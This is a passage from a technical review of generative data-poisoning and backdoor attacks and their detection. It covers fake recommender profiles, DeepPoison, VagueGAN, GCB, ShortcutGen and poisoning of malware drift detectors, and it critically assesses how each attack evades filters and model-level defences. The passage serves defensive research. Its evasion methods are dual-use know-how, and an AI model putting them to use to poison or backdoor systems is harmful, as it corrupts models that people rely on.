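In the last of these experiments, Muñoz-González and colleagues varied the size of the victim's training set from 1,000 to 10,000 images, with poison at 20% of the total. They trained five generators with an evasion weight of 0.1 and tested each one five times at every size. The gap between the poisoned and the clean classifier narrowed as the set grew, even though the number of poisoning points grew in proportion. They attribute this to models being more stable when trained on more data.

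Older attacks also weaken as the training set grows. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* reports this for two methods that optimize individual points, tested against a classifier of ones and sevens with the poison held at 3% of the clean data. This matters for interpreting pGAN's two-class results, because the victims there trained on only 500 images per class, at the small end of the range, where the attack works best. Muñoz-González and colleagues add that targeted attacks and backdoors can still succeed against models with large training sets.

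## Other generative attacks and what their discriminators do

In pGAN, the discriminator compares each poisoning point with genuine data of the same label, so its output is a rough substitute for a filter. Other attacks keep the generator but use the discriminator differently. In some, it imitates the detector the attacker expects to face. In others, it only keeps images realistic, supplies meaningless patterns for the victim to learn, or is part of the model under attack. The discriminator's role matters because the generator learns to avoid only what the discriminator can detect.

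### Fake customers for recommender systems

The discriminator comes closest to a real detector in attacks on recommender systems, which use other people's ratings to suggest films or products to a user. In a shilling attack, the attacker opens fake accounts whose ratings push a chosen item up or down the recommendations. Each poisoning point is a whole user profile (all the ratings from one account), and the defender tries to filter out accounts that do not behave like real customers.

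Simple shilling attacks give themselves away. In the "average attack", each fake user gives the target item the top rating and gives a random set of other items their average ratings. If half of a film's viewers rate it 1 and the other half rate it 5, the fake users give it 3, which no real viewer did. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles*, wanted fake users with individual tastes. Their attack, AUSH, has three parts:

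1. The attacker picks real users as templates and copies a sample of each one's ratings.
2. The generator adds ratings for some "selected items", such as products popular with the customers the attacker wants to reach. The target item gets the top rating.
3. The discriminator tries to tell the finished profiles from real ones, and the generator trains against it.

The generator's loss also has a reconstruction term, which rewards it for reproducing the template user's ratings of the selected items, and a "shilling" term for extra effects such as low ratings for competitors. *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) extended AUSH into an attack called Leg-UP. Leg-UP also trains its generator to maximize the attack's success on a surrogate recommender, and it learns the thresholds that it uses to produce whole-star ratings,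 whereas AUSH rounds. In both attacks, the attacker can see everyone's ratings, which many sites publish, but not the recommender. The attacker can also create only a limited number of fake accounts, with a limited number of ratings in each, since some sites accept ratings only from people who have bought the product.

Lin and colleagues describe the profiles from both attacks as "virtually undetectable" by the state-of-the-art detection method. The claim covers only one method in each paper and doesn't address how the profiles would look as a group. Every fake profile in AUSH rates the same selected items and the same target. A discriminator that scores profiles one at a time cannot detect this repetition, but a defender who compared accounts could look for it.

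The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes two attacks, RecUP and GSA-GANs, that use existing detectors of malicious users to check whether the generated accounts would escape detection. Passing this check is little evidence that the accounts would evade other detectors. The survey also describes TrialAttack, in which an extra discriminator estimates how much influence a fake profile would have on the recommender. Although it is called a discriminator, this network serves the same purpose as pGAN's classifier.

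More recent attacks add written reviews, because profiles that contain only numbers fit poorly with recommenders that also learn from text. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2024) train a generative adversarial network based on the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, in *Review-Incorporated Model-Agnostic Profile Injection Attacks on Recommender Systems*, and claim that its profiles are hard to detect. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) presents a similar attack, RAGAN, for attackers who have only part of the data. The paper's three criteria for a practical attack are limited knowledge, transfer and imperceptibility. Reviews make a profile more complete but also give the defender more to examine. A detector that uses only ratings cannot test whether the reviews look genuine.

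### Keeping an altered image close to the original

For images, a discriminator often measures how closely a picture resembles genuine ones, which is different from whether it would pass a filter. *DeepPoison* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adds faint features of one class to training images of another, for example features of nines to images of fours. The model then misclassifies unaltered test images, so the attacker does not need to add a trigger to them. In this example, the model would presumably read ordinary nines as fours.

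The attacker has the complete training set and a network that extracts features in the same way as the victim's model. The loss is

$$
L=L_{\text{GAN}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{FE}}+\beta\,L_{\text{pert}} .
$$

The first term is the usual adversarial loss between generator and discriminator. $L_{\text{pert}}$ measures the pixel difference between the altered image and the original, and $L_{\text{FE}}$ measures the distance between the altered image's features and the ones the attacker wants to plant. Raising $\beta$ relative to $\alpha$ puts more weight on evasion, if evasion means looking like the original.

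Chen and colleagues describe their design as one generator and two discriminators, one that limits the alteration and one that stands in for the target model. The second is actually the feature extractor, which stays fixed while the generator trains, so it cannot show which points remain hard to fit after retraining, as pGAN's classifier can.

With 7% of the training set poisoned, the attack succeeded in up to 91.74% of cases on two collections of face photographs, LFW and CASIA. It worked better between similar classes, probably because there is less to change. Chen and colleagues tested two kinds of detector. For digits and small photographs, they used an autoencoder and flagged images that it reconstructed badly. For faces, they extracted features and grouped them with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that marks isolated points as outliers. DeepPoison kept a high success rate after both.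 Attacks that stamped the same glasses or watermark on every face did much worse, because the stamped images clustered together.

Chen and colleagues report only the attack's success after the defence, not the share of poison removed or the false positive rate. They also do not vary $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to show how much evading detection weakens the attack.

They also misread their statistical test. They compared DeepPoison with four other stealthy attacks, hypothesized that DeepPoison was worse, and took any p-value above 0.05 as proof that the hypothesis was false. A p-value above 0.05 means only that the data give no strong reason to reject the hypothesis. With the defences in place, all four p-values were between 0.13 and 0.57, so the test does not establish any advantage for DeepPoison.

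The feature term also pulls the altered fours towards the nines in the victim's feature space, which may create a weakness that the discriminator cannot correct. If the poisoned images keep their original label, a defender who checked the labels would find a group of "fours" among the nines, although a clustering rule that ignores labels could merge them with genuine nines.

### When the defender sees only models

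In federated learning, many clients, such as phones, train a shared model without handing over their data. A server sends out the current model, each client trains it on its own data and returns the result, and the server averages the returned models. The defender cannot filter training points, so a detector has to check the returned models and reject suspicious clients.

*A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents VagueGAN, an attack for this setting, and a defence against it. The attacker controls one or more clients but cannot access the server or other clients' data and models. A controlled client could also tamper with its own training, but in this attack it only replaces its data with the same number of generated images, keeps the labels, and trains normally. The images are meant to be vague,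 which means close enough to genuine data that the resulting model looks ordinary, but noisy enough that it performs worse.

To get vague images, Sun and colleagues deliberately hold the discriminator back with a suppression factor $\kappa$ between 0 and 1:

$$
\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\log\big((1+\kappa)D(x)\big)\big]+\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log\big(1-(1+\kappa)D(G(z))\big)\big].
$$

A higher $\kappa$ makes the attack more damaging but easier to detect, so the weight on evasion falls as $\kappa$ rises. Raising $\kappa$ from 0.1 to 0.4 had this effect in experiments on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The generator's training also stops after roughly half the passes it needs to converge.

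Their explanation of $\kappa$ does not hold, however. They derive that the ideal generator's probability density is $(1-\kappa)/(1+\kappa)$ times that of the genuine data. At $\kappa=0.2$ this would be two thirds of the genuine density everywhere, which is impossible because both densities must integrate to one. Substituting $E(x)=(1+\kappa)D(x)$ gives the objective of an ordinary generative adversarial network. An ideal discriminator would cancel the factor by scaling down its output, and the ideal generator would still reproduce the genuine data. Any effect of $\kappa$ must therefore come from imperfect training, and early stopping may account for much of it.

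The damage varied greatly between datasets. When 30% of clients were malicious and all clients had similar data, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 84.8% on Fashion-MNIST and from 76.3% to 71.9% on CIFAR-10. On Mini-ImageNet, a harder set of 100 classes, it fell from 49.3% to 29.4%, while flipping labels lowered it by only about seven points.

### A stealth score with a blind spot

Sun and colleagues measure stealth on the models. They use principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce each returned model to the two directions in which the models vary most. They then calculate

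$$
S_t=\frac{1}{\lVert u_t-u_t^{p}\rVert},
$$

where $u_t$ is the average position of the honest models in round $t$ and $u_t^p$ is that of the poisoned ones. They consider the attack detectable below about 0.05, which corresponds to a distance of more than 20. The score requires knowing which clients are malicious, so it is a tool for evaluating attacks and not a detector.

The score also depends only on the two averages. A tight group of poisoned models in the middle of a widely scattered honest group would score excellently, even though the two groups clearly differ in spread. Sun and colleagues noticed this kind of difference and based their Model Consistency-Based Defence (MCD) on it. Images from one generator tend to resemble one another, so a client that trains on them round after round returns unusually similar models.

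MCD collects the reduced models over 80 rounds and computes the centre of each client's models and their footprint, which is their average distance from that centre. The server trains its own model as a trusted reference, adds similar clients to form a baseline, and scores each client by how far its centre and footprint depart from that baseline. It removes every client whose score exceeds a multiple of the median, with the multiple set between 1 and 3.

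The table gives average results over ten runs on Fashion-MNIST with 20 clients, six of them malicious. Accuracy was 87.97% without an attack and 84.77% under VagueGAN with no defence. UMAP is another method of reducing models to two dimensions.

| Defence | Malicious clients found, label flipping | Found, light image noise | Found, VagueGAN | Accuracy under VagueGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 5.3 | 4.2 | 0.9 | 84.97% |
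| UMAP | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 84.91% |
| MCD | 6.0 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 87.89% |

Four other defences, which compare the directions of client updates or cluster the clients, also failed to separate the VagueGAN clients from the honest ones. The attack thus evaded every older defence in the comparison, but the new defence almost always detected it.

These are counts of malicious clients found, with no matching figures for honest clients removed. Sun and colleagues do publish individual scores from one run with four malicious clients, which allow a rough check. The malicious clients' centres were on average about 3.2 from the honest clients' centres, equivalent to a stealth score of about 0.31, far above the danger level. Their footprints were between 0.9 and 1.4, compared with 3.3 to 8.3 for honest clients. The median score was about 1.6, the four malicious clients scored at least 7.9, and the highest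 honest score was 3.5. With a multiple of 3, MCD would remove all the malicious clients and no honest ones. With a multiple of 1.5, it would also remove four of the 16 honest clients.

The published scores do not quite match the printed formula, which penalizes large footprints as well as small ones. Two honest clients with the largest footprints should score about 6 but scored below 1, so the calculation in this run apparently penalized only footprints that were too small.

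MCD also leaves time for the poison to do harm, because the server picks five clients per round in this set-up and so waits for about 20 models from each client before the first check. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the defence relies on the attacker using the same generator throughout. The consistency may disappear if the attacker varies the generator.

### Triggers that already occur in the images

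An attacker, such as a hired annotator, may be able to change labels but not images. Every poisoned image is then genuine, so detectors that ignore labels don't help. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents GCB, a backdoor attack for this setting that uses a generator to choose which images to mislabel.

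Since the attacker cannot stamp a trigger on the training images, the trigger has to be something that some of them already contain, such as a certain background colour. GCB finds it with three networks. The generator receives an image, its true label and a switch $c$, and redraws the image with the trigger if $c=1$ and without it if $c=0$. The discriminator compares the results with genuine images. A recognition network $Q$ tries to work out from the redrawn image which way the switch was set. The loss is

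$$
L=L_{\text{GAN}}+\lambda L_{\text{info}},\qquad
L_{\text{info}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(c\mid G(x,c))\big],
$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the recognition term. The two terms together favour a pattern that occurs in real pictures and is easy to recognize. Conditioning on the true label steers the pattern away from features that define the classes.

The attacker then applies $Q$ to the real training images, relabels the highest-scoring ones as the target class, and later uses the generator to add the trigger to any input. Xu and colleagues tested what each part contributes. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the whole training set relabelled, the full attack caused 100% of triggered images to be classified as the target class. Without the discriminator, the success rate was 9%, because the generator found patterns that satisfied $Q$ but matched nothing in real images. The rate was 43% without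 the recognition term and 99% without the label condition. The discriminator therefore mainly increases the potency of this attack.

In the title of the GCB paper, "stealth" also refers to a small loss of clean accuracy. When an attacker relabels images that share certain features, the model also misclassifies test images with those features, which make up a similar share of the test set. A conventional attack that relabels 10% of the data can therefore lower accuracy by many points, which the victim may notice. Averaged over six image datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, traffic signs, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet), GCB reached 92.1% success with 0.5% of labels changed and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points. A baseline attack needed 10% of labels to reach 50.9% success and lowered clean accuracy by 8.6 points. With access to only a tenth of the training data, GCB reached 90.3% success on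 CIFAR-10 and 68.2% on CIFAR-100.

Xu and colleagues also tested GCB against nine recent backdoor defences, after which its success rate averaged 87.0%. Six defences left it at 100%. Only MSPC reduced it substantially, to 23.9%, and the next most effective defence left it at 71.6%. BadNets, a simple backdoor that stamps a fixed patch on images, averaged 11.0% against the same nine defences. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs possible triggers from a trained model, gave GCB models scores similar to those of clean models. STRIP, which blends an input with other images and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously stable, did not separate triggered images from clean ones.

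Xu and colleagues tested defences against wrong labels. The attack still succeeded at least 78% of the time against five training methods designed to tolerate them. CleanLab, a tool that flags examples when the model gives their label a low probability, also failed. This was because the relabelled images share a pattern that the model learns easily, so the model was often more confident about them than about correctly labelled images. A loss filter trained on the poisoned data would have the same difficulty.

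A person checking the labels could detect the attack. With 0.5% poison on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the attacker relabels 250, which would be just under 5% of the target class if all of them came from other classes. A reviewer checking 100 randomly chosen images from that class would expect to find about five with an obviously wrong label. The review takes more work when there are a thousand classes, and some datasets contain that many accidental label errors. Still, the visible mismatch between image and label leaves the attack open to detection. Its discriminator does not check for this mismatch because it compares generated images with genuine ones under their true labels.

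### A random network that supplies shortcuts

Some people poison images to protect them. If the owner of a photograph collection alters each picture slightly before publishing it, a company that scrapes the collection may end up with a useless model. van Vlijmen, Kolmus and colleagues (2022), in *Generative Poisoning Using Random Discriminators*, propose such a method, ShortcutGen. It perturbs every training image by at most 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel and leaves the labels alone. The generator minimizes

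$$
\min_{\Psi}\;\mathcal{L}\big(F_{\text{init}}(G_\Psi(x)+x),\,y\big),
$$

where $\Psi$ stands for the generator's parameters, $G_\Psi(x)$ is the perturbation, $y$ is the true label and $F_{\text{init}}$ is the "discriminator". It is an image classifier with random initial weights, which never trains and never has to tell real images from fake ones.

Van Vlijmen and colleagues train their generator to make images easier to classify, whereas pGAN aims to raise the classifier's loss. The victim model learns the added pattern instead of the objects and fails on clean images, where the pattern is missing. They first tried a well-trained classifier as the discriminator, but this lowered accuracy by only 2%. They conjecture that a trained network leads the generator towards features that also help with genuine images, while a random one links images to labels arbitrarily and so encourages useless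 shortcuts.

A model trained on clean CIFAR-10 images reached 94.1% accuracy, while one trained for 60 passes through the poisoned data reached 10.5%, about what guessing would give. Training the generator took two hours, compared with ten days for the earlier method DeepConfuse, which keeps updating both networks. A victim who stopped training after the fourth pass would still have had a model with 61% accuracy. To weaken this early-stopping defence, van Vlijmen and colleagues trained a second generator on randomly altered images and combined the two perturbations. This lowered the best accuracy during training to 41% and the final accuracy to 6.4%. The combined poison transferred to four other network designs, leaving final accuracies between 5.9% and 13.6%. It worked far less well on images unlike those the generator had trained on, lowering accuracy on an ImageNet subset only from 89.6%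 to 85.4%.

The attack's only provision for evasion is a hard limit on pixel changes, which concerns human viewers. Van Vlijmen and colleagues did not test any detector of poisoned data. A filter that removes high-loss points would probably be useless, since the poison is designed to have low loss. A filter that looks for a minority of unusual points would have no such minority to find, because every image is perturbed. However, a defender with even a small clean test set would discover the poisoning at once from the gap between training and test accuracy, though the gap would not show how to repair the images.

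### The other VagueGAN

*VagueGAN*, a preprint by Faisal and Jhuma (2025), describes an attack with the same name as the one by Sun and colleagues, but it targets systems that generate images and has no connection with federated learning. The attack has a generator, a discriminator and a third network, PoisonerNet, which adds a small perturbation $\delta$ to an input image $x$ to give a poisoned image $x'$. During training, each input has a 30% chance of being poisoned. PoisonerNet trains alongside the generator it attacks, so the attacker would need to take part in training, not just supply data.

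The generator and discriminator are the system under attack, and PoisonerNet minimizes

$$
L_P=-\text{BCE}(D(x'),1)+\lambda_{\text{s}}\lVert x'-x\rVert^2+\lambda_{\text{TV}}\,\text{TV}(\delta)-\lambda_{\text{HF}}\,\text{Lap}(\delta).
$$

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is small when the discriminator classifies the poisoned image as real. The second term keeps the image close to the original, TV penalizes abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and the last term rewards fine detail. Faisal and Jhuma say the first term encourages the discriminator to accept the poisoned image. But with the minus sign, minimizing the formula trains PoisonerNet to produce images that the discriminator rejects. The discriminator's role therefore depends on whether the formula or the description is right.

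This is one of the few generative attacks with a measured detection rate. Faisal and Jhuma applied spectral signatures, a method that finds the main direction of variation among the features of all training examples, and flagged the 10% of examples furthest along it. Of the flagged examples, 30.0% were poisoned, and they made up 10.5% of all the poison. With 30% of the examples poisoned, flagging 10% at random would give 30% and 10%, so the detector did no better than chance. But the features came from the attack's own discriminator, which had been trained to accept poisoned images as real. A network that the defender trained separately might have done better.

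Faisal and Jhuma tested the backdoor by putting a small square in the corner of the input and measuring how much the output changed in that corner. The average change was 0.0236 on a scale from $-1$ to 1. They did not compare this with an unpoisoned generator, whose output would probably change there too, since the image is one of the generator's inputs. The training poison they describe consists of PoisonerNet's perturbations, not the square, so it is unclear why the model should have learned to respond to a square. One passage describes the data as a single drawing plus synthetic variations, but another describes it as CelebA faces and part of CIFAR-10.

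Faisal and Jhuma also passed the poisoned generator's output through Stable Diffusion, an image generator that builds pictures by removing noise step by step, and concluded that the poison transfers to diffusion models. But Stable Diffusion was never trained on the poison. It received an outline of the poisoned picture and a text prompt, and any change to the outline would change its result. The experiment is therefore not evidence that poisoned training data can evade a filter and implant a backdoor in a diffusion model.

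## How damage trades against detectability in the measurements

Each evasion weight gives an attacker one compromise between damage and detectability. Researchers can repeat the attack at many weights, keeping the dataset, model, amount of poison and detector the same, and plot damage against the share of the poison that the detector rejects at a stated false positive rate. If more damage always comes with more rejection, the two trade off in the usual sense. Complete curves are rare in the literature because many experiments report damage without rejection rates, or outlier scores without damage.

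### Damage before and after filtering

A researcher can measure damage by training on all the data, poison included, or by filtering first and training on what remains, and the results can differ greatly. The table uses invented numbers and assumes damage is proportional to the number of poisoning points that pass the filter.

| Evasion weight | Poison rejected | Rise in error, no filter | Rise in error after filtering |
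|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 12 points | 0 points |
| 0.25 | 60% | 8 points | 3.2 points |
| 0.5 | 20% | 5 points | 4.0 points |
| 0.75 | 5% | 2 points | 1.9 points |
| 1 | 5% | 0 points | 0 points |

Without a filter, a weight of 0 looks best for the attacker. With a filter, that attack achieves nothing, and the best weight is 0.5. Damage after filtering is low at both ends of the range of weights because the filter removes the most aggressive poison and the most cautious poison is harmless.

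Paudice and colleagues measured the damage from poison designed without regard to detection, both with and without a filter. On Spambase, a collection of e-mails, poison equal to 20% of the clean data raised a linear classifier's error from 11.2% to 19.5%. With a nearest-neighbour filter fitted to trusted data, the error was 11.4% at every poisoning level from 0 to 20%, so the filter apparently removed all the poison. On handwritten ones and sevens, the same amount of poison raised the error from 3.7% to 39.1% without a filter, but only to 7.9% with a filter set to keep 90% of genuine points. That filter raised the error to 4.4% even when there was no poison, so the attack added 35.4 percentage points to the error of the unfiltered model and 3.5 to that of the filtered one.

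Papers report damage differently. Koh and colleagues report it after filtering, while in their regression experiments Carnerero-Cano and colleagues report the unfiltered error and the effect of each defence separately.

### A curve that ends in a cliff

Frederickson and colleagues came close to plotting a full curve of damage against detectability on synthetic data with two features. They added one poisoning point to 50 clean ones, so the poison was just under 2% of the total, and trained a LASSO classifier. The attacker kept the poison within a chosen distance of the nearest clean example. The defender rejected any point whose nearest neighbour was further away than a threshold of 1, 3 or 5. The researchers varied the attacker's distance limit from 0 to 10 and averaged 50 runs at each setting.

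Without a filter, the single poisoning point cut accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. With defender thresholds of 1, 3 and 5, accuracy fell only to 94.1%, 94.2% and 93.9%, a loss of about 2 points instead of 8.3. The poison passed the filter when the attacker's distance was below the defender's threshold, but above the threshold the filter removed it and the attack had no effect.

The drop is sudden partly because the attacker's constraint and the defender's detector use the same rule, and partly because there is only one poisoning point, which the filter either keeps or removes. If the poison were spread over many distances, or if the detector measured something else, the filter would probably remove it more gradually.

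Frederickson and colleagues conclude that the defender benefits from a very sensitive detector in this case. Their figures hardly support this, because the three thresholds gave results within 0.3 points of one another and the middle one did best. Having a filter mattered much more than how strict it was. They also point out that a sensitive filter makes it harder for the model to adapt to legitimate changes in the data, since new kinds of genuine examples also look like outliers.

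The cliff is a particular problem for an attacker who does not know the threshold, because staying too far inside it loses a little damage and crossing it loses everything. Suppose that damage equals the distance $d$ the attacker chooses, and that the defender's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and $T$. The poison passes with probability $1-d/T$, so the expected damage is

$$
d\left(1-\frac{d}{T}\right),
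$$

which is largest at $d=T/2$, where it equals $T/4$. An attacker who knew the threshold could always place the poison just inside it and would achieve $T/2$ on average. In this example, ignorance of the threshold halves the expected damage.

Defenders can use this uncertainty. *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) describes a game in which the attacker chooses how far to place the poison from the centre of the data, and the defender chooses the radius of a filter and is penalized for removing genuine points. The paper argues that the game is very unlikely to have a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, a pair of fixed choices that neither side would want to change. The attacker would place the poison just inside any fixed radius, and the defender would respond by shrinking the radius. Eventually the filter would discard so much clean data that the defender would prefer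 to widen it again. Each side therefore does better by choosing at random among several settings.

The harm from discarding clean data also limits how strict a sensible filter can be. According to *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks* (2024), a rational defender stops trimming when the harm exceeds the benefit, and accepts the risk from the remaining poison.

### Outlier scores on real data

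Frederickson and colleagues also varied how far the attacker let the poison move from the clean data on their three real datasets, and scored the poison with the same four detectors as in their first experiment. In general, the further the poison could move, the higher its outlier score. They describe a clear trade-off between outlier score and attack strength for all 12 combinations of dataset and detector.

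However, the curves plot outlier scores against the attacker's distance, not against damage. The accuracy figures come only from the synthetic data, so the experiments do not show how much damage the attacker gives up for a lower score on e-mails or credit applications. A rising score also does not show when the poison becomes detectable, because that depends on how many clean points score higher.

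Frederickson and colleagues expect the trade-off to depend on the model as well. They suggest that an attack on a model less sensitive to its training data will be easier to detect than an equally damaging attack on a more sensitive one. They present this in a conceptual diagram and do not test it.

### Varying the evasion weight in pGAN

Muñoz-González and colleagues used five evasion weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and measured the damage after filtering for each. They used threes and fives from MNIST, with the poison labelled "5", and sneakers and ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST, with the poison labelled "ankle boot". For each weight they trained five generators and tested each ten times, with poison making up 0 to 40% of the training set. The defender fitted a detector for each class to 500 trusted images and set its threshold to keep 95% of genuine points.

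On MNIST, the lowest weight did the most damage, raising the error from 2.5% without poison to more than 12% when 40% of the training set was poison. A weight of 0.1 was also the most damaging on Fashion-MNIST, but it raised the error less, even though the error without poison was higher, at 4.75%. Muñoz-González and colleagues take this as a sign that the damage depends on the shape of the classification problem as well as on how well the classes separate.

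Poisoning 40% of the training set is a more extreme attack than it may seem. The victim trained on 1,000 images, 500 from each class, and the poison replaced genuine images of the class whose label it carried. With 400 poisoned images, only 100 genuine fives remained, so 80% of the images labelled "5" were poison. Some of the damage may therefore come from the loss of genuine fives. The results at high evasion weights are a rough check on this, because the poison there is close to ordinary generated fives. That poison did less damage, so the design of the poison did matter.

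The damage results don't include a weight of 0. The lowest weight tested did the most damage, so the experiment cannot show whether damage after filtering would fall at an even lower weight, as it does in the invented example.

### Why extra stealth gained little against this filter

On MNIST, Muñoz-González and colleagues also measured how much of the poison the detector rejected, using two thresholds that rejected 10% and 5% of the genuine points on average. At every weight from 0.1 upwards, the detector rejected a smaller share of the poison than of the genuine points, so it did worse than deleting images at random. They attribute this to the generator putting less emphasis on rare kinds of genuine digits, which makes its output more typical of the class than the real data.

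An attacker facing this filter had almost nothing to gain from a higher weight. At the threshold that rejected 5% of genuine points, the filter would remove fewer than 20 of 400 poisoning points even at a weight of 0.1. Raising the weight could save only those few points, and it made all the others considerably less damaging.

Something other than the discriminator may also help the poisoning points evade detection. Muñoz-González and colleagues found that the rejection rate was "not very high" even at a weight of 0, when the discriminator had no influence on the generator. They suggest this is because threes and fives are similar, so an image that looks like a three is still close to genuine fives.

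The detector was also crude. It scored each image by its distance to the fifth nearest of 20 random trusted images. That distance covers the closest quarter of the sample, so the score mostly reflects whether an image lies in the general region of its class. A detector that used all 500 trusted images would be more sensitive to small local differences, and a higher evasion weight might help more against it.

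### Comparison with label flipping

Muñoz-González and colleagues compared pGAN with label flipping because attacks that solve the bilevel problem need too much computation for networks of this size. They expected ordinary label flipping to do more damage than pGAN when no filter was used but to be easier to detect, which would make the comparison unfair. They therefore flipped only images whose features were close to the average of the other class, so that a flipped digit already resembled the class it joined.

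Against the same filter on MNIST, pGAN with an evasion weight of 0.1 did more damage than this restricted form of label flipping. Label flipping increased both false positives and false negatives, while pGAN was designed only to increase false positives, which gives the attacker more control over the model's errors. Paudice and colleagues had found that label flipping did more damage than optimized poison after filtering, but they optimized that poison without accounting for the filter.

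The comparison with pGAN gives error rates but not the share of flipped digits that the filter rejected, so it does not separate damage from detectability. Label flipping may have done less damage because the filter removed more of its poison or because the poison that got through was less harmful. The comparison also covers only one evasion weight for pGAN and one selection rule for label flipping, so it does not show that pGAN is more damaging at every level of detectability.

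### Detecting the poisoned model instead of the poison

A defender who fails to filter the training set can still examine the trained model. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, study this situation for backdoor attacks on image classifiers. They call an attack robust if the backdoor survives the defender's attempt to repair the model, and detectable if the defender can tell that the model has a backdoor. They define both properties as games whose outcomes a researcher averages over many repetitions.

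In the robustness game:

1. The defender collects $n$ clean images and $m$ poisoned ones, may filter them, and trains a model.
2. The defender repairs the model with $r$ trusted images and may change how it runs when deployed.
3. The researcher measures the accuracy on clean images, $A_{\text{CDA}}$, and the attack success rate, $A_{\text{ASR}}$. The success rate is the share of triggered images that the model puts in the attacker's class, minus the share that belongs there anyway.

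The defence's score is $\mathbb{E}[A_{\text{CDA}}-A_{\text{ASR}}]$, the expected difference between clean-data accuracy and attack success rate. A defender therefore can't win by resetting the model, which would remove the backdoor but also destroy the accuracy.

In the detectability game:

1. The researcher trains one model on $n$ clean and $m$ poisoned images, and another on $n+m$ clean images.
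2. A coin flip decides which model the defender receives, along with $r$ trusted images but not the training set.
3. The defender guesses whether the model has a backdoor.

The result is the share of correct guesses, but in the experiments Lukas and Kerschbaum report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a poisoned model receives a higher anomaly score than a clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

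The attacker controls the trade-off here through the number of poisoned images rather than an evasion weight. More poison makes the backdoor harder to remove but easier to notice. Lukas and Kerschbaum call the two extremes over-poisoning and under-poisoning.

They also developed stronger defences. They repair a model by continuing to train it on trusted images while pushing its internal representation of images away from the original model's and keeping its parameters close to their old values. They detect a backdoor by searching for a pattern that fools the original model but not the repaired one. This method detected backdoors better than Neural Cleanse at every amount of poison they tested. The table shows its results for BadNets, which relabels the images it stamps, and for a variant that stamps only images of the target class and leaves their labels unchanged.

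| Dataset and attack | Poisoned images | Attack success before repair | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, labels unchanged | 750 | 60% | 0.81 |
| ImageNet, BadNets | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet, BadNets | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

Five poisoned images among CIFAR-10's 50,000 were enough for a fairly reliable backdoor that the defender could barely detect. On ImageNet, which has 1.23 million images, an attack about as difficult to detect hardly worked. The ImageNet figures are less certain because Lukas and Kerschbaum trained only three models for each setting and repeated the experiment three times. Each repetition compares three poisoned models with three clean ones, giving nine pairs, so reversing the ranking of one pair changes that repetition's AUC by 0.11.

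Lukas and Kerschbaum count a model as repaired if the attack succeeds at most 5% of the time and accuracy has fallen by no more than two percentage points. On CIFAR-10, repairing a model whose training data included ten poisoned images lowered its accuracy by about one point, while repairing one with 2,000 lowered it by nearly two. With trusted images equal to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, they repaired models attacked with any of six published methods. On ImageNet they needed 2.5%. When they used only 1% there, BadNets still succeeded 20% of the time and two subtler attacks more than 40% of the time.

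Lukas and Kerschbaum found no data poisoning attack that was both robust to repair and undetectable. One attack, which used an adversarially designed trigger, was nearly undetectable on ImageNet, with a detection AUC of 0.55 and a 46% success rate. Repair with 2.5% trusted data reduced its success rate to 2%. They then designed an attack to resist their own repair method. It splits a trigger into eight pieces, puts one piece in each poisoned image, and shows the model several pieces at test time. It still succeeded at least 35% of the time after repair with 5% trusted data, but it was easy to detect. Only an attacker who controlled the training process could both survive repair and avoid detection, with a success rate of at least 75% after repair and an AUC of at most 0.66.

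This evidence does not prove that the two aims conflict. The six published attacks were not optimized against these defences, and the main experiments varied only the amount of poison. An attacker who optimized the trigger for both aims might do better. Lukas and Kerschbaum also acknowledge that they offer limited insight into the effects of a trigger's size, complexity and location.

Their results also do not apply to filters on training data. The robustness game includes a filtering step, but the experiments test only defences applied after training. A person might easily spot a BadNets image with a visible patch and a wrong label, even when the model's anomaly score is ordinary. Conversely, spreading the effect over more points to get past a filter might leave a stronger trace in the model and make the attack easier to detect after training.

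### When poison has to look unusual

Some defenders deliberately train on outliers. Malware changes over time, so a classifier trained on old samples gets worse. According to *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, the predominant remedy is active learning, in which experts periodically label new samples and the defender retrains the classifier on them. Expert labelling is expensive, so a defender may select only the samples that differ most from the existing training data. Poison that looks ordinary may then never enter the training set, because selection favors samples with high outlier scores.

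Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied an attack on such a system. The defender has a malware classifier and a drift detector, which scores how far each new program departs from the training data. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker trains surrogate models on 10% of the defender's original data and uses them to compute a trigger, a fixed change to a program's features that does not affect how the program works.
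2. The attacker adds the trigger to harmless programs. Their label, "benign", is correct, so checking labels does not reveal the poison.
3. The defender adds the most unusual new programs to the training set and retrains both models.
4. The attacker adds the same trigger to malware.

The attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the malware benign and the drift detector does not rank it among the most unusual samples, which a human analyst would inspect. In most experiments the analyst could inspect 500 samples. The trigger therefore has to make harmless programs look unusual before retraining and let malware look ordinary afterwards.

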